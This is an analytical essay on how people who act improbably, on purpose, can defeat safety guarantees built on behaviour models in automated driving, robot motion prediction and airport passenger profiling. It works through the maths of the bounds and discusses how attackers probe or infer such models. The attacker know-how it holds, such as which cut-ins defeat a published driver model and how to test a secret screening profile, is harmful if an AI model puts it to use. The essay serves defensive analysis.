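# How adversaries exploit published models of behaviour by acting improbably

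## How a model of other people becomes part of a safety guarantee

Machines that work among people must act on an estimate of what those people will do next. Engineers often supply the estimate as a behaviour model, which gives a probability to each action another person might take and which they usually fit to recorded data. When they prove that the machine is safe, or bound the probability that it causes harm, the behaviour model is one of their premises. An adversary who knows or can guess the model may choose an action to which it gives almost no probability. The problem arises in automated driving, terrorism risk analysis and game playing.

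The makers of an automated car might record thousands of hours of motorway traffic and fit a behaviour model to the recordings. Drivers who have just merged ahead of another car almost never brake to a standstill on an open road, so the model estimates that this happens once in a million merges. Using that figure as a premise, the makers prove that the car, at the following distance it keeps, will have serious collisions less often than the law allows. Then a driver who wants a crash, perhaps for the insurance money, merges in front of the car and brakes to a standstill. The proof contains no mistake, the car kept the distance that the proof assumed, and the figure is still correct for everyone else on the road, but it does not apply to a driver who is trying to crash.

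That car is invented, but drivers who hit automated cars on purpose probably exist. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews reports that the robotaxi company Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator between August 2025 and March 2026, and covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one of them an SUV cut off a Waymo, the Waymo stopped, and the SUV reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. The reviewers think the driver did this on purpose. Most of the other crashes look like ordinary human error. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, 24 times while it was stopped at a stop sign or a light. One case in 78 is weak evidence for a rate, since the account comes from Waymo's own report and the review leaves out attempts that caused no injury and set off no airbag. A guarantee for a car on real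 roads has to cover both the many careless drivers and the rare deliberate one.

### What "safe relative to the world model" means

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest general account of such guarantees. It describes a system as guaranteed safe when three components together produce a quantitative assurance about it. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions change them. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable; for a car, it might require a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving. The verifier checks the system against the specification inside the world model and returns a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows.

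The scheme comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described a verifier that takes models of a system and its environment, along with a property, and determines whether the system has that property in that environment. If it doesn't, the verifier usually also provides a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation. Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

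Dalrymple and colleagues formalise the idea in an appendix. The system's policy π is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, and *m* is the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range. "Safe relative to the world model" means only that the system meets this condition. The number ψ(π, *m*) depends on the model and not on the actual road, so if the makers replace *m* with a model in which drivers brake more wildly, the number changes even though the car has not. In the motorway example, *m* contains the one-in-a-million figure.

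They allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and there are ten thousand steps, this bound is about 99 per cent. The bound is sound as long as somebody can justify the value of ε, which is hardest to do when another person is looking for the steps at which the model fails. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and the question is then whether the particular assumptions about people are sound.

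### Probabilities or a list of possibilities

*9.2.2 Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of LaValle's (2020) textbook on robot planning, presents the choice between the two as a game between a robot and "nature", which stands for whatever the robot does not control. If the designers have gathered statistics by observing nature, they can give each of its actions a probability and pick the robot action with the lowest expected cost. If they know only what nature *can* do, they pick the action whose worst outcome has the lowest cost. Computer scientists call a model that lists possible behaviours without probabilities nondeterministic, which is misleading because the word suggests chance in ordinary use.

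In LaValle's example, the robot and nature have three actions each. When nature's actions have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the robot does best with its second action, at an expected cost of −1, which is a gain. Worst-case reasoning picks the first action, which never costs more than 1. If the probabilities are instead 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, minimizing expected cost also picks the first action. Good statistics therefore lead to a better decision, but only if, as LaValle says, nature keeps choosing as it did in the trials the designers observed. Even when he lets nature's probabilities depend on what the robot does, nature does not adapt its strategy from one trial to the next. For worst-case reasoning, he suggests imagining a spiteful nature that already knows the robot's move.

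Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues made an early attempt to use fitted probabilities in a formal proof in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014). They modelled the driver of the car under study, but the method would also work for drivers of other cars. They collected over an hour of driving from several people in a simulator, with a phone app that prompted the drivers to take calls or text when the researchers wanted them distracted. For each kind of situation, they sorted the predicted paths over the next 1.2 seconds into those that stayed in the lane, moved to the left lane or drifted off the road, and used the share of paths in each group as its probability. Because these estimates are rough, they replaced each probability *p* with a range from CL × *p* to (2 − CL) × *p*, where CL is their confidence in the measurements, and checked the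 worst case within the ranges. At 95 per cent confidence, a probability of 0.10 becomes a range from 0.095 to 0.105.

Ranges like these cover measurement errors, but they do little to account for actions that nobody performed in the simulator. An action with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero, and one estimated at one in a million stays within five per cent of that. The team also used ranges based on statistical likelihood, which in principle leave some room for unseen actions. The drivers in the model are attentive or distracted, and none of them is trying to crash.

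Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, make the statistical approach more cautious. They consider many theories of the world and assume that one is correct, though nobody knows which. Each theory has a probability given the data and makes its own prediction of harm from a proposed action. They choose the theory for which probability times predicted harm is largest. Once there is enough data, the true theory is the most probable one. The chosen theory is no more probable but has at least as large a product, so it must predict at least as much harm, and its prediction is an upper bound on the real risk.

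This result requires the observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a driver who changes his behaviour after studying the car violates that requirement. Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound for data that are not independent. Both bounds require the true theory to have some weight from the start, so if the truth includes a hostile driver, some theory in the set has to include him.

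Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards modelling people nondeterministically, by listing a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is. They want humans to be able to inspect the world model, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. Listing behaviours keeps the model readable but loses some predictive accuracy. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. The behaviours can themselves be probabilistic, so the set can include both "brakes hard once in a thousand merges" and "brakes hard every time".

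Hostile people play no part in that argument. The paper mentions adversaries elsewhere, as a reason to distrust testing, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. It also doesn't use nondeterminism throughout. In its example of an automated car, the paper expects the models of scenarios, including other road users, to be stochastic, with some parts learned from data. It relies on monitors that check the assumptions while the car drives and hand over to a backup system when an assumption fails. A car built this way could well contain the fitted premise from the motorway case.

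Designers could instead list everything that is physically possible. Seshia and colleagues explained in 2016 that this works badly in traffic because a model of rush hour that admits too many behaviours produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Formal methods had their early successes on things like device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is well defined, unlike on a city street. The difficulty is deciding which reports are spurious. For example, a report of an SUV reversing twice into a stationary car would have looked spurious before such a crash happened.

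LaValle raises a more philosophical objection in *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020). For virtually any worst-case decision, one can find prior probabilities that would have led to the same choice, with most of the weight on the worst outcomes, and then ask what justifies them. This is a fair point about decisions, but it has less force against a guarantee, because a proof that covers every behaviour in a set holds whichever of them occurs and needs no prior. The designers still have to justify which behaviours the set includes.

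### Three kinds of people who do the improbable

An improbable action is one that is physically possible but very unlikely under the behaviour model, such as stopping dead on an open motorway just after a merge. People do such things for different reasons, which may not be visible from the car behind.

An *accidental rule-breaker* acts improbably because of error, distraction or impairment, without considering the model. An example is a driver who is drunk, has dropped a phone, or has mistaken a plastic bag for a dog.

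An *opportunist* exploits the system's known caution for convenience and doesn't want a collision. Examples are a driver who noses into a gap because the automated car always gives way, and a pedestrian who steps out because it always stops. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this possibility in passing when they warn that a good test record may not last if people start driving more aggressively around automated cars.

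A *deliberate adversary* chooses an action because it harms or defeats the system. Someone who boxes the car in to strand its passenger is a deliberate adversary, even if he doesn't want a collision.

A rough way to tell these drivers apart is to imagine different software in the car. The drunk driver would do the same thing, while the opportunist and the adversary might well act differently, because they act partly on how the car behaves. The test is better at sorting motives than crashes, because an opportunist who misjudges a gap ends up in a collision he never wanted, and the crash report may look just like a careless driver's.

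### What counts as a published model

An adversary may need to know very little about the model: the SUV driver only had to expect that the Waymo would stop. But the more an outsider can learn about which actions the model treats as rare, the more precisely he can choose among them. For this purpose, a model counts as published whenever an outsider can learn this. A research paper may describe it, as Sadigh and colleagues described their method, or a standard may contain it. A company may release code, or driving data from which others can fit a close copy. Even if nobody releases anything, outsiders may be able to infer the rule from how the system behaves. Understanding AI found that the mistakes Waymo's cars made were almost always due to excessive caution, and anyone who spends an afternoon at a busy junction might conclude the same.

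*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, as the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. An annex to *UN Regulation No. 157*, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains a model of a "competent and careful" driver. The model helps to sort sudden cut-ins into preventable ones, which an automated lane-keeping car must avoid, and unpreventable ones. The modelled driver reacts once the other car is more than 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g.

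Anyone can calculate which cut-ins would make the modelled driver crash. If the automated car is closing on the merging car at 10 metres a second, and the merging car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by about 21 metres before the speeds match. If the cut-in leaves less room than that, an approved car may fail to avoid a crash, so the published model is useful to someone who wants to cause one. The drafters do expect machines to avoid some of these "unpreventable" crashes. The model also contains no probabilities and represents the automated car's own driver, not the people who cut in.

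Keeping the assumptions secret would remove one of the framework's main attractions. Dalrymple and colleagues list as a benefit that developers must state all their assumptions, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. But publishing the one-in-a-million figure so that regulators can dispute it also reveals it to a driver who wants a crash.

The guarantee depends on people continuing to act improbably no more often than the fitted probability implies, however the car behaves and whoever has studied the model. Drunk and distracted drivers come closest to meeting that condition. Opportunists may act improbably more often as they learn how the car behaves, and it is unclear whether a deliberate adversary does so at any stable frequency.

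## How an action the model calls rare becomes certain

To bound the risk for the motorway car, its makers combine two quantities for each thing the merging driver might do. The behaviour model gives an action *a* the probability *p*(*a*). The gap between the cars, their speeds and the automated car's software determine *h*(*a*), the chance that a serious collision follows if the driver takes that action. The risk per encounter is a sum over all his possible actions:

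risk under the model = Σ *p*(*a*) × *h*(*a*)

A deliberate adversary does not draw his action from *p*. He takes the action with the largest *h*(*a*), so the risk in an encounter with him is

risk from an adversary = max *h*(*a*)

and *p* has dropped out. In the sum, a tiny *p*(*a*) makes a dangerous action negligible, but it does nothing to restrain someone who has decided to take that action.

### One cut-in, worked through

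Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance that a driver who has just cut in front of an automated car will brake fully. If he does, the automated car, at the distance it keeps, hits him half the time. Everything else that drivers do after a merge adds a crash risk of one in a billion. The risk under the model is 0.000001 × 0.5 + 0.000000001, or about 5 in 10 million per encounter. A driver who wants the crash brakes fully every time, so the risk is one half, about a million times as large, although the car and its software are the same.

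Real traffic mixes the two kinds of driver. If *s* is the hostile share, the total risk is (1 − *s*) × 5.01 in 10 million, plus *s* × ½. This is twice the modelled risk when *s* is about one in a million. Under the model, a fleet that meets ten million merging cars a year should expect about five serious collisions. If ten of those drivers were hostile, it should expect about five more.

More generally, the hostile share that doubles the risk is roughly the modelled risk divided by the worst *h*(*a*). If engineers make the car ten times safer among ordinary drivers without changing its response to full braking, a tenth as many hostile drivers are enough to double its risk. Engineers could do this only by reducing the harm from other actions. Those actions add almost nothing in this example, so the effect matters more for cars whose modelled risk comes from many sources. A given number of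 hostile drivers adds the same absolute risk as before, but that is now a larger part of the total.

The makers would also struggle to notice such a share of hostile drivers in their data, because it raises the frequency of full braking only from one to two per million merges. A record of a million merges has a 37 per cent chance of containing no hostile driver, and two cases of full braking would be unsurprising at either frequency.

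Real adversaries are less competent than this one. They misjudge speeds, lose their nerve or brake too gently. A lower success rate raises the hostile share needed to double the risk only in proportion. If a hostile driver causes a collision in one attempt out of ten instead of one out of two, that share rises from about one in a million to about five in a million.

The adversary needs to know *h*, while the published model contains *p*. But *p* is a clue to *h*, because the makers use it to decide where caution is worth its drawbacks. A longer gap slows the car down and encourages other drivers to merge into it. If the makers lengthened the gap until full braking was harmless, they would reduce the risk per encounter by 5 in 10 million. If the model had given full braking a probability of one in a thousand, the same gap would reduce the risk by a thousand times as much, and they would probably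 keep it. A car tuned to a behaviour model is therefore likely to have its weakest protection against actions the model treats as improbable. Some of those actions are harmless, such as merging with the hazard lights on, so an attacker still has to search among them.

### How much misbehaviour a guarantee can absorb

People never behave exactly as a fitted model predicts, so a guarantee is useful only if it tolerates small differences. Modest differences can increase the risk only modestly. Let *q*(*a*) be the real probability of each action, and suppose that for some number *K*, *q*(*a*) is at most *K* × *p*(*a*) for every action *a*. Then the real risk is at most *K* times the modelled risk. This is because *h*(*a*) is never negative, so each term *q*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) is at most *K* × *p*(*a*) × *h*(*a*), and adding up the terms preserves the inequality.

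This ratio bound limits the risk from careless people. If no action by drivers on a holiday weekend is more than three times as common as the model predicts, the risk is at most about 15 in 10 million. The makers don't need to know which actions have become more common or why.

For the adversary, *q* is 1 and *p* is one in a million for full braking, so the smallest *K* that satisfies the condition is a million. The bound on the risk is then a million times 5.01 in 10 million, or 0.501, against a true risk of 0.5. Although almost exact, the bound is of almost no use, since a car that crashes half the time satisfies it. If a share *s* of drivers is hostile, full braking has probability (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s*, and *K* is 1 − *s* + *s*/*p*. If one driver in a million is hostile, *K* is almost exactly 2, which matches the doubling in the cut-in example.

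Encounters usually last for more than one action. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each action given everything before it. If each real probability is at most *K* times the modelled one, then over *T* steps the real probability of any sequence is at most *K*ᵀ times the modelled probability. Applying the one-line proof to sequences instead of single actions shows that harm grows by a factor of at most *K*ᵀ. A factor of 2 at each of 20 steps allows an increase of 1,048,576 times, so a driver who is only mildly unusual at every step can weaken the guarantee about as much as one who brakes fully once. Even a factor of 1.1 allows an increase of almost 14,000 times over 100 steps. Careless drivers will seldom come near these limits because their errors don't all push towards a crash, but an adversary can make every action do so.

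Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, limit an imaginary adversary over the whole sequence of steps instead of at each step. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. The adversary may multiply the probability of each transition, but the product of his multipliers along any path must not exceed a limit η. He can reach that limit in one step or over many. They prove that the worst expected cost he can cause equals the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, of the original cost at level 1/η, which is roughly the average cost in the worst 1/η of cases.

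At a budget of 1 the adversary can change nothing, and CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. As the budget grows without limit, CVaR tends to the largest possible cost. For the cut-in, with *h*(*a*) as the cost of each action, CVaR is the modelled 5 in 10 million at a budget of 1, about 5 in 10,000 at a budget of 1,000, and one half at a budget of a million. A larger budget changes nothing, since full braking already fills the whole of the worst fraction. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a toy example with the same structure. At level 0.1, which is a budget of 10, the adversary raises the probability of one transition from 0.1 to 1 and cuts the alternative from 0.9 to zero.

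A designer who plans with CVaR must choose a budget that reflects how wrong they think the model might be. Engineers who trust their statistics to within a factor of 1,000 would calculate a risk of about 5 in 10,000, but a driver who brakes on purpose is not limited by that budget, and the risk he poses is a thousand times higher than they calculated. It makes more sense to treat the budget as an allowance for some share of drivers being hostile. A budget of 1,000 allows for about one hostile driver in a thousand, as long as hostile drivers choose nothing with a lower modelled probability than full braking. If they find an equally harmful action with a modelled probability of one in a billion, the same budget allows for only about one hostile driver in a million.

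*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that a multiplier affects only events with nonzero probability. If the model gives probability zero to reversing into a stationary car, *K* × *p*(*a*) is zero for every *K*, so the ratio bound holds only if nobody ever does it. With such a model, the SUV driver who hit the stopped Waymo twice would have taken the car outside any guarantee based on this bound.

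The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues allows for all these cases because a world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the verifier must cover every distribution in the set, then a set containing only *p* yields the sum, a set containing every possible distribution yields the maximum, and the set of all *q* that stay within *K* times *p* yields something in between. How well the guarantee protects against an adversary depends on whether the set includes a distribution in which the driver always brakes.

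### Predictors that discard unlikely actions

A model fitted with a smooth curve rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero, but the software that uses the model often treats unlikely actions as impossible by ignoring whatever falls below a likelihood threshold. It does this because a robot that avoids every place a person could physically reach may find no route across the room. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that a person can always move in a way to which the model gives too little probability, and that the robot may then plan unsafe paths that appear safe.

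Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, built a predictor that uses the threshold in an especially clear way. Their robot shares a room with a walker and doesn't know which of two goals the walker is heading for. It holds a belief, meaning a probability for each goal, and updates the belief as it watches. The prediction then works as follows:

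1. For each goal, the model gives a likelihood to every heading the walker might take. The predictor averages these likelihoods, weighting each goal by its current probability.
2. It keeps every heading whose average likelihood is at least the threshold δ, and discards the others.
3. It treats the remaining headings as equally possible. For each of them it calculates where the walker would be a moment later and how the robot's belief would have changed.
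4. It repeats this from each new position and belief, up to the planning horizon. The robot then plans a path that avoids every position in the resulting set.

After the second step, every heading above the threshold counts equally, and a heading just below it does not count at all.

In their running example, headings follow a normal distribution around the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. When the robot is sure of the goal, the likelihood of walking straight towards it is about 0.51 per radian, and the likelihood falls below 0.2 at about 61 degrees to either side. With a threshold of 0.2, a walker who turns further than that and keeps going leaves the predicted set, and the robot has planned as if he could not. Other thresholds give other limits, which follow from the same normal curve:

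| Likelihood threshold (per radian) | Widest turn the predictor keeps | Total probability of the discarded headings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 126° | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 81° | 7% |
| 0.2 | 61° | 17% |
| 0.3 | 46° | 30% |

The threshold applies to each heading separately, so the unlikely headings it drops can together account for a sixth of the probability the model assigns at any moment. This matters less for an ordinary walker, who may swerve around a chair and then turn back, and whose later positions can still lie inside the predicted set. A hostile walker would keep turning towards the robot's path. Keeping every heading, including a complete reversal, would require a threshold below about 0.00017. The predictor would then return everywhere the walker can reach, so the model would no longer narrow the prediction. Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a threshold makes the predicted set overly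 optimistic.

The threshold predictor was designed for a different problem, in which the model is wrong about an ordinary person. In the test, the walker heads for a third goal, midway between the two that the robot knows about. In simulation, a standard Bayesian predictor, which calculates a probability for each future position, gave too little probability to the walker's actual path, and the robot collided with him. The threshold predictor counted walking straight ahead as a likely action even with a threshold of 0.2, and the robot went around him safely.

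The ratio bound helps explain the difference. Suppose the two known goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right of the walker's true course, far enough away that these angles barely change. At each step, his heading is then about 0.61 times as likely as one aimed directly at a known goal. These factors multiply, so after ten steps his path is about 150 times less likely than a direct one. The Bayesian predictor multiplies them and drops the path. The threshold predictor tests each heading separately, and a likelihood of 0.31 passes every time. It therefore handles a long run of mildly unlikely headings well but fails on a single very unlikely one.

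The team repeated the test with a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and a human participant, and reports that the result confirmed the simulation. A motion-capture system measured the participant's position 200 times a second. Both tests are demonstrations and do not measure collision rates. More importantly for guarantees, the walker in both tests was only trying to reach his goal, and did not try to hit the robot or make it crash.

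Their mathematical result has the same scope. Suppose every action that is likely enough given the walker's true goal is also likely enough under the robot's current belief. Then the predicted set contains every position the walker can reach by actions that are each above the threshold. The robot can therefore be wrong about the exact probabilities, provided it sorts actions correctly into likely and unlikely. A hostile walker breaks this guarantee even when the sorting is correct, by choosing actions the robot has discarded as unlikely.

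The researchers also consider a walker who either goes straight, with small deviations, or moves at random. The robot starts out 90 per cent sure that he moves at random. If he is in fact going straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of it. It takes longest when he holds a course 15 degrees off the straight line, the least likely action that still passes the threshold. The researchers suggest that the robot guard against both kinds of walker until the longest time has passed, and then only against what is likely under its new belief. This is reasonable if the walker stays the same kind, but someone who means harm could walk straight for 11.2 seconds and then turn, when the robot has narrowed its precautions the most. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2021) followed this work with a journal article, *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*.

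Another way to choose which actions to keep is to measure how many recorded paths the prediction captures. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, trained a model on eight people who each steered a simulated vehicle to avoid a robot vehicle. The method takes the actions the model rates most probable and widens the range of controls around them by increasing amounts, producing a series of nested predicted regions. Each region's probability is the share of human trajectories that stay entirely within it, which ranged from 75% to 100% in the study. A probability of 1 means that no recorded trajectory left the region. Because all the participants were trying to avoid a collision, this gives little reassurance about someone who is trying to cause one.

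### Errors at a moment someone chose

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound in Dalrymple and colleagues looks safer than the ratio bound because it requires only a limit ε on model errors at each of *n* steps, not an estimated ratio for every action.

The proved property holds in reality if the model is right at every step. The probability of that is the chance that the model is right at the first step, times the chance that it is right at the second given that it was right at the first, and so on. If each of the *n* factors is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this bound to hold, ε has to limit the chance of error at each step given everything that has happened so far, including what the other driver has seen and done.

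The product form is convenient but not essential. If ε limits only the overall chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is still no more than *n* × ε, however the errors cluster. With ε at one in a million and ten thousand steps, this bound differs from the product form by only 0.005 percentage points, so clustered errors are not the main difficulty.

An adversary changes ε itself. At the step where he has decided to brake, the chance that the model is wrong is 1, so that step's factor in the product is 1 − 1 = 0. The whole product is then zero, however close to 1 the other 9,999 factors are, and the bound gives no guarantee for a drive on which the car meets him.

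A defender of the bound could reply that ε was always an average over drives, and that hostile drivers are rare enough to fit within it. This is partly right. Suppose a hostile driver brakes in front of the car in one of every hundred drives, and each drive lasts ten thousand steps. The model then makes one error per million steps, which is the rate ε allows, and about 99 per cent of drives go as the proof predicts.

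But the bound counts every model error as a possible failure, and errors caused by careless drivers are usually harmless. Suppose each drive has only ten steps at which another car is close enough for an unexpected action to cause a collision. If errors occur at random, one in a thousand falls on those ten steps, so one drive in 100,000 includes an error that could do harm. If an adversary waits for one of those steps, one drive in a hundred includes such an error at the same ε. The frequency of errors is unchanged and the bound still holds, but dangerous errors are a thousand times as frequent because the adversary chose when they happen. People reassured by the car's record among careless drivers were relying on a safety margin that the bound does not guarantee.

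Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors and a backup system, which help when the first sign of error comes before the danger, as it might with a drunk driver who has been weaving for a kilometre. The hostile driver's merge looks normal, and his first improbable action is to brake fully. By the time the backup system takes over, the car is already too close behind him.

The makers could repair the bound by adding a term for adversaries. If at most a fraction *v* of drives include an adversary, and ε limits the model's errors on all the others, the proved property holds with probability at least 1 − *v* − *n* × ε. If *v* is one in a million, the bound is still 99 per cent to three decimal places. But someone would have to justify the value of *v*, and the recordings of ordinary traffic that supplied ε may contain no hostile drivers from which to estimate it.

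## How an attacker learns which actions the model treats as unlikely

To exploit a model's low probabilities, an adversary first has to find them. If the makers have published the model, he can read it, as anyone can read the driver model in UN Regulation No. 157. Otherwise he can watch the system. Someone who follows a robotaxi for a few days learns what gap it keeps, which suggests which actions its makers thought they could ignore. Watching is slow because unusual situations seldom come up on their own, so he may create them by merging a little too close or touching his brakes to see what the car does. Researchers have similarly probed trained driving predictors by querying them repeatedly.

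The attacker can also fit a substitute model to his own motorway recordings, without going near the system. Both this model and the makers' model estimate how the same drivers behave, so full braking after a merge will be very rare in both. He can search the substitute for other rare actions as often as he likes, unnoticed. It is least reliable for the rarest actions, on which neither model has much data, and it doesn't show how the car responds. He would probably still want to probe the car before relying on the substitute.

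### Testing a secret passenger profile

Airport security is an example of a system open to probing. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) describes how it worked, based on news articles, interviews with airport staff and leaks in the congressional record. At check-in, software compared data about each passenger with a secret profile that the FAA had derived from past terrorist activity, and gave the passenger a threat index. It flagged the passengers with the highest indexes on each flight, somewhere between 3 and 8 per cent, along with a few people chosen at random. Flagged passengers went through a closer search, and everyone else went through only the standard checkpoint.

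A passenger-screening profile is a crude behaviour model that estimates who is likely to bring a weapon on board. Under this model, an attack by someone with a low risk score is improbable, and a group can find such a person by trial. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight, unarmed and with no plan to do harm, and he notes whether the system flags him. If it does, the group sends somebody else. Once a member has flown repeatedly without being flagged, the group sends him with a weapon.

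Suppose the airport has enough staff to search 8 per cent of passengers closely. If it picks them all at random, every attacker faces an 8 per cent chance of a close search on every trip, and avoiding one on a test flight does not make one less likely on the next. If it picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random, a member whose test flights have shown that the profile does not select him faces only the random 2 per cent.

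The effect on arrests is smaller than this fourfold difference suggests. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume, with numbers they admit are arbitrary, that a close search catches an armed attacker 75 per cent of the time and the standard checkpoint 25 per cent. With random selection, the airport catches 29 per cent of attackers (0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92). With the profile, it catches 26 per cent of tested attackers (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98). The paper gives the loss as four percentage points, but on its own figures the loss is three.

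Against attackers who have not tested the profile, the airport may do much better. If the profile flags half of them, the airport catches 51 per cent. With these numbers, the profile is less secure than random selection only if more than 88 per cent of attackers test it first, although Chakrabarti and Strauss write that any such system is bound to be less secure. They could answer that the groups patient enough to test the profile are also the most dangerous, which seems a fair reason to give those groups more weight.

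A group can't be sure a member is safe to send after one flight without being flagged, because the cut-off score for being flagged depends on who else is on board. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how quickly repeated probes remove this uncertainty. The real scores were confidential, so they tried several bell-shaped distributions. With a moderately good profile, terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30. With a highly tuned one, the averages were 70 and 20, and the standard deviation was 20 in both cases. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and number of probes, with 75 randomly generated fellow passengers on each probing flight. When the group required four unflagged probes before attacking, the airport caught fewer attackers than it would have with random selection. At six probes the profile contributed nothing. The quality of the profile made little difference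 to either result.

A better profile flags more of the group's members but does nothing about the one it misses. The simulation measures only his chance of arrest, not how many people the group used up to find him. The highly tuned profile would flag about five in six members on their first flight, so a group would have to try about six people on average to find one who passes once. A small group might not have that many.

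The method also needs a member's index to stay much the same between the probes and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss think it would, because the Justice Department certified the profile only periodically and the FAA presumably left it unchanged in between. They also assume that the police will not arrest a terrorist who flies unarmed, and that groups have enough money, patience and variety among their members. As evidence of variety, they list known terrorists and suspects, including a young Californian who fought for the Taliban and a British citizen accused of trying to set off explosives in his shoes. These examples show variety among terrorists in general, but a single group may be much more uniform.

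The government kept the profile secret, arguing that criminals could easily defeat it if they had the details. But passengers could tell when they had been picked, because guards unpacked their bags, questioned them or sent them to a separate line. In 1997 Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive, described working out from a label on his luggage that an airline had singled him out. A group needs to know only whether each member is picked, not what the profile contains.

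Chakrabarti and Strauss proposed also hiding whether a passenger had been flagged. The airport could put flagged passengers' checked bags through a better scanner out of sight, or build a combined metal detector and X-ray scanner and let an officer discreetly switch on the X-ray. They also argued that a group cannot probe the weapons search itself, because a member caught with a weapon goes to prison.

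This last argument holds only if failing a probe has serious consequences, and before the September 11 attacks it often did not. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the airlines' checkpoint guide permitted knives with blades under four inches, and screeners who found small knives usually gave them back. According to one of the plotters, three of the hijackers had carried box cutters on earlier surveillance flights without trouble. Probing an automated car can carry just as little risk, since a driver who merges slightly too close to a robotaxi loses nothing if the car handles the merge safely.

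### Probing can also put an attacker off

In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) pointed out that Chakrabarti and Strauss had left out deterrence. A group that probes may be discouraged by the results and give up an attack that would have succeeded. Their model therefore includes a deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which a group will go ahead.

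In one example, a lone terrorist will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25 per cent. The standard checkpoint would stop him 20 per cent of the time, and the closer search given to flagged passengers would stop him 85 per cent of the time. The profile has a 60 per cent chance of flagging him, and no passengers are selected at random. If he doesn't probe the system first, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41 per cent, so he attacks. If he does probe, he has a 60 per cent chance of learning that the system flags him, in which case he gives up because his chance of success is only 15 per cent. The other 40 per cent of the time, he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success. His overall chance of carrying out a successful attack is then 0.4 × 0.80, or 32 per cent, so probing makes the airport safer.

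This outcome depends heavily on the attacker working alone. If he has one accomplice whose rating is independent of his, the chance that at least one of them passes unflagged is 64 per cent, and the pair succeeds 51 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent without probing. Probing can also undo deterrence. If the profile flagged terrorists 90 per cent of the time, an attacker who did not probe would put his chance of success at about 21 per cent and decide not to attack. A group of ten members with independent ratings that probed would succeed about 52 per cent of the time.

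Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for several terrorists, and they doubt that groups have many independent members to try. Intelligence services may recognise that members are connected, and flagging one would then make them more likely to flag the next. Chakrabarti and Strauss's argument depends on members being independent and on a large supply of recruits. Neither paper has data on how far real groups meet those conditions.

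Martonosi and Barnett's other point is that better baseline screening may matter more than better profiling. When random selection is rare, the chance of stopping an attacker at the airport is roughly

chance of stopping him = *p*₁ + *C* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

where *p*₁ is the chance that the standard checkpoint catches him, *p*₂ is the same chance for the closer search, and *C* is the chance that the profile flags him. They guess values of 20, 50 and 50 per cent, which give 35 per cent. Raising this to 40 per cent takes an improvement of five percentage points in the equipment that everyone passes through, if the closer search improves equally because it includes the standard one. To get the same gain from profiling alone, the FAA would have to raise *C* from 50 to about 67 per cent.

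Deterrence can then magnify the gain. If groups' thresholds are spread evenly between 25 and 75 per cent, those five points reduce the probability of a successful attack from 52 to 42 per cent. Martonosi and Barnett call their numbers "mildly educated" guesses and decline to base policy recommendations on them.

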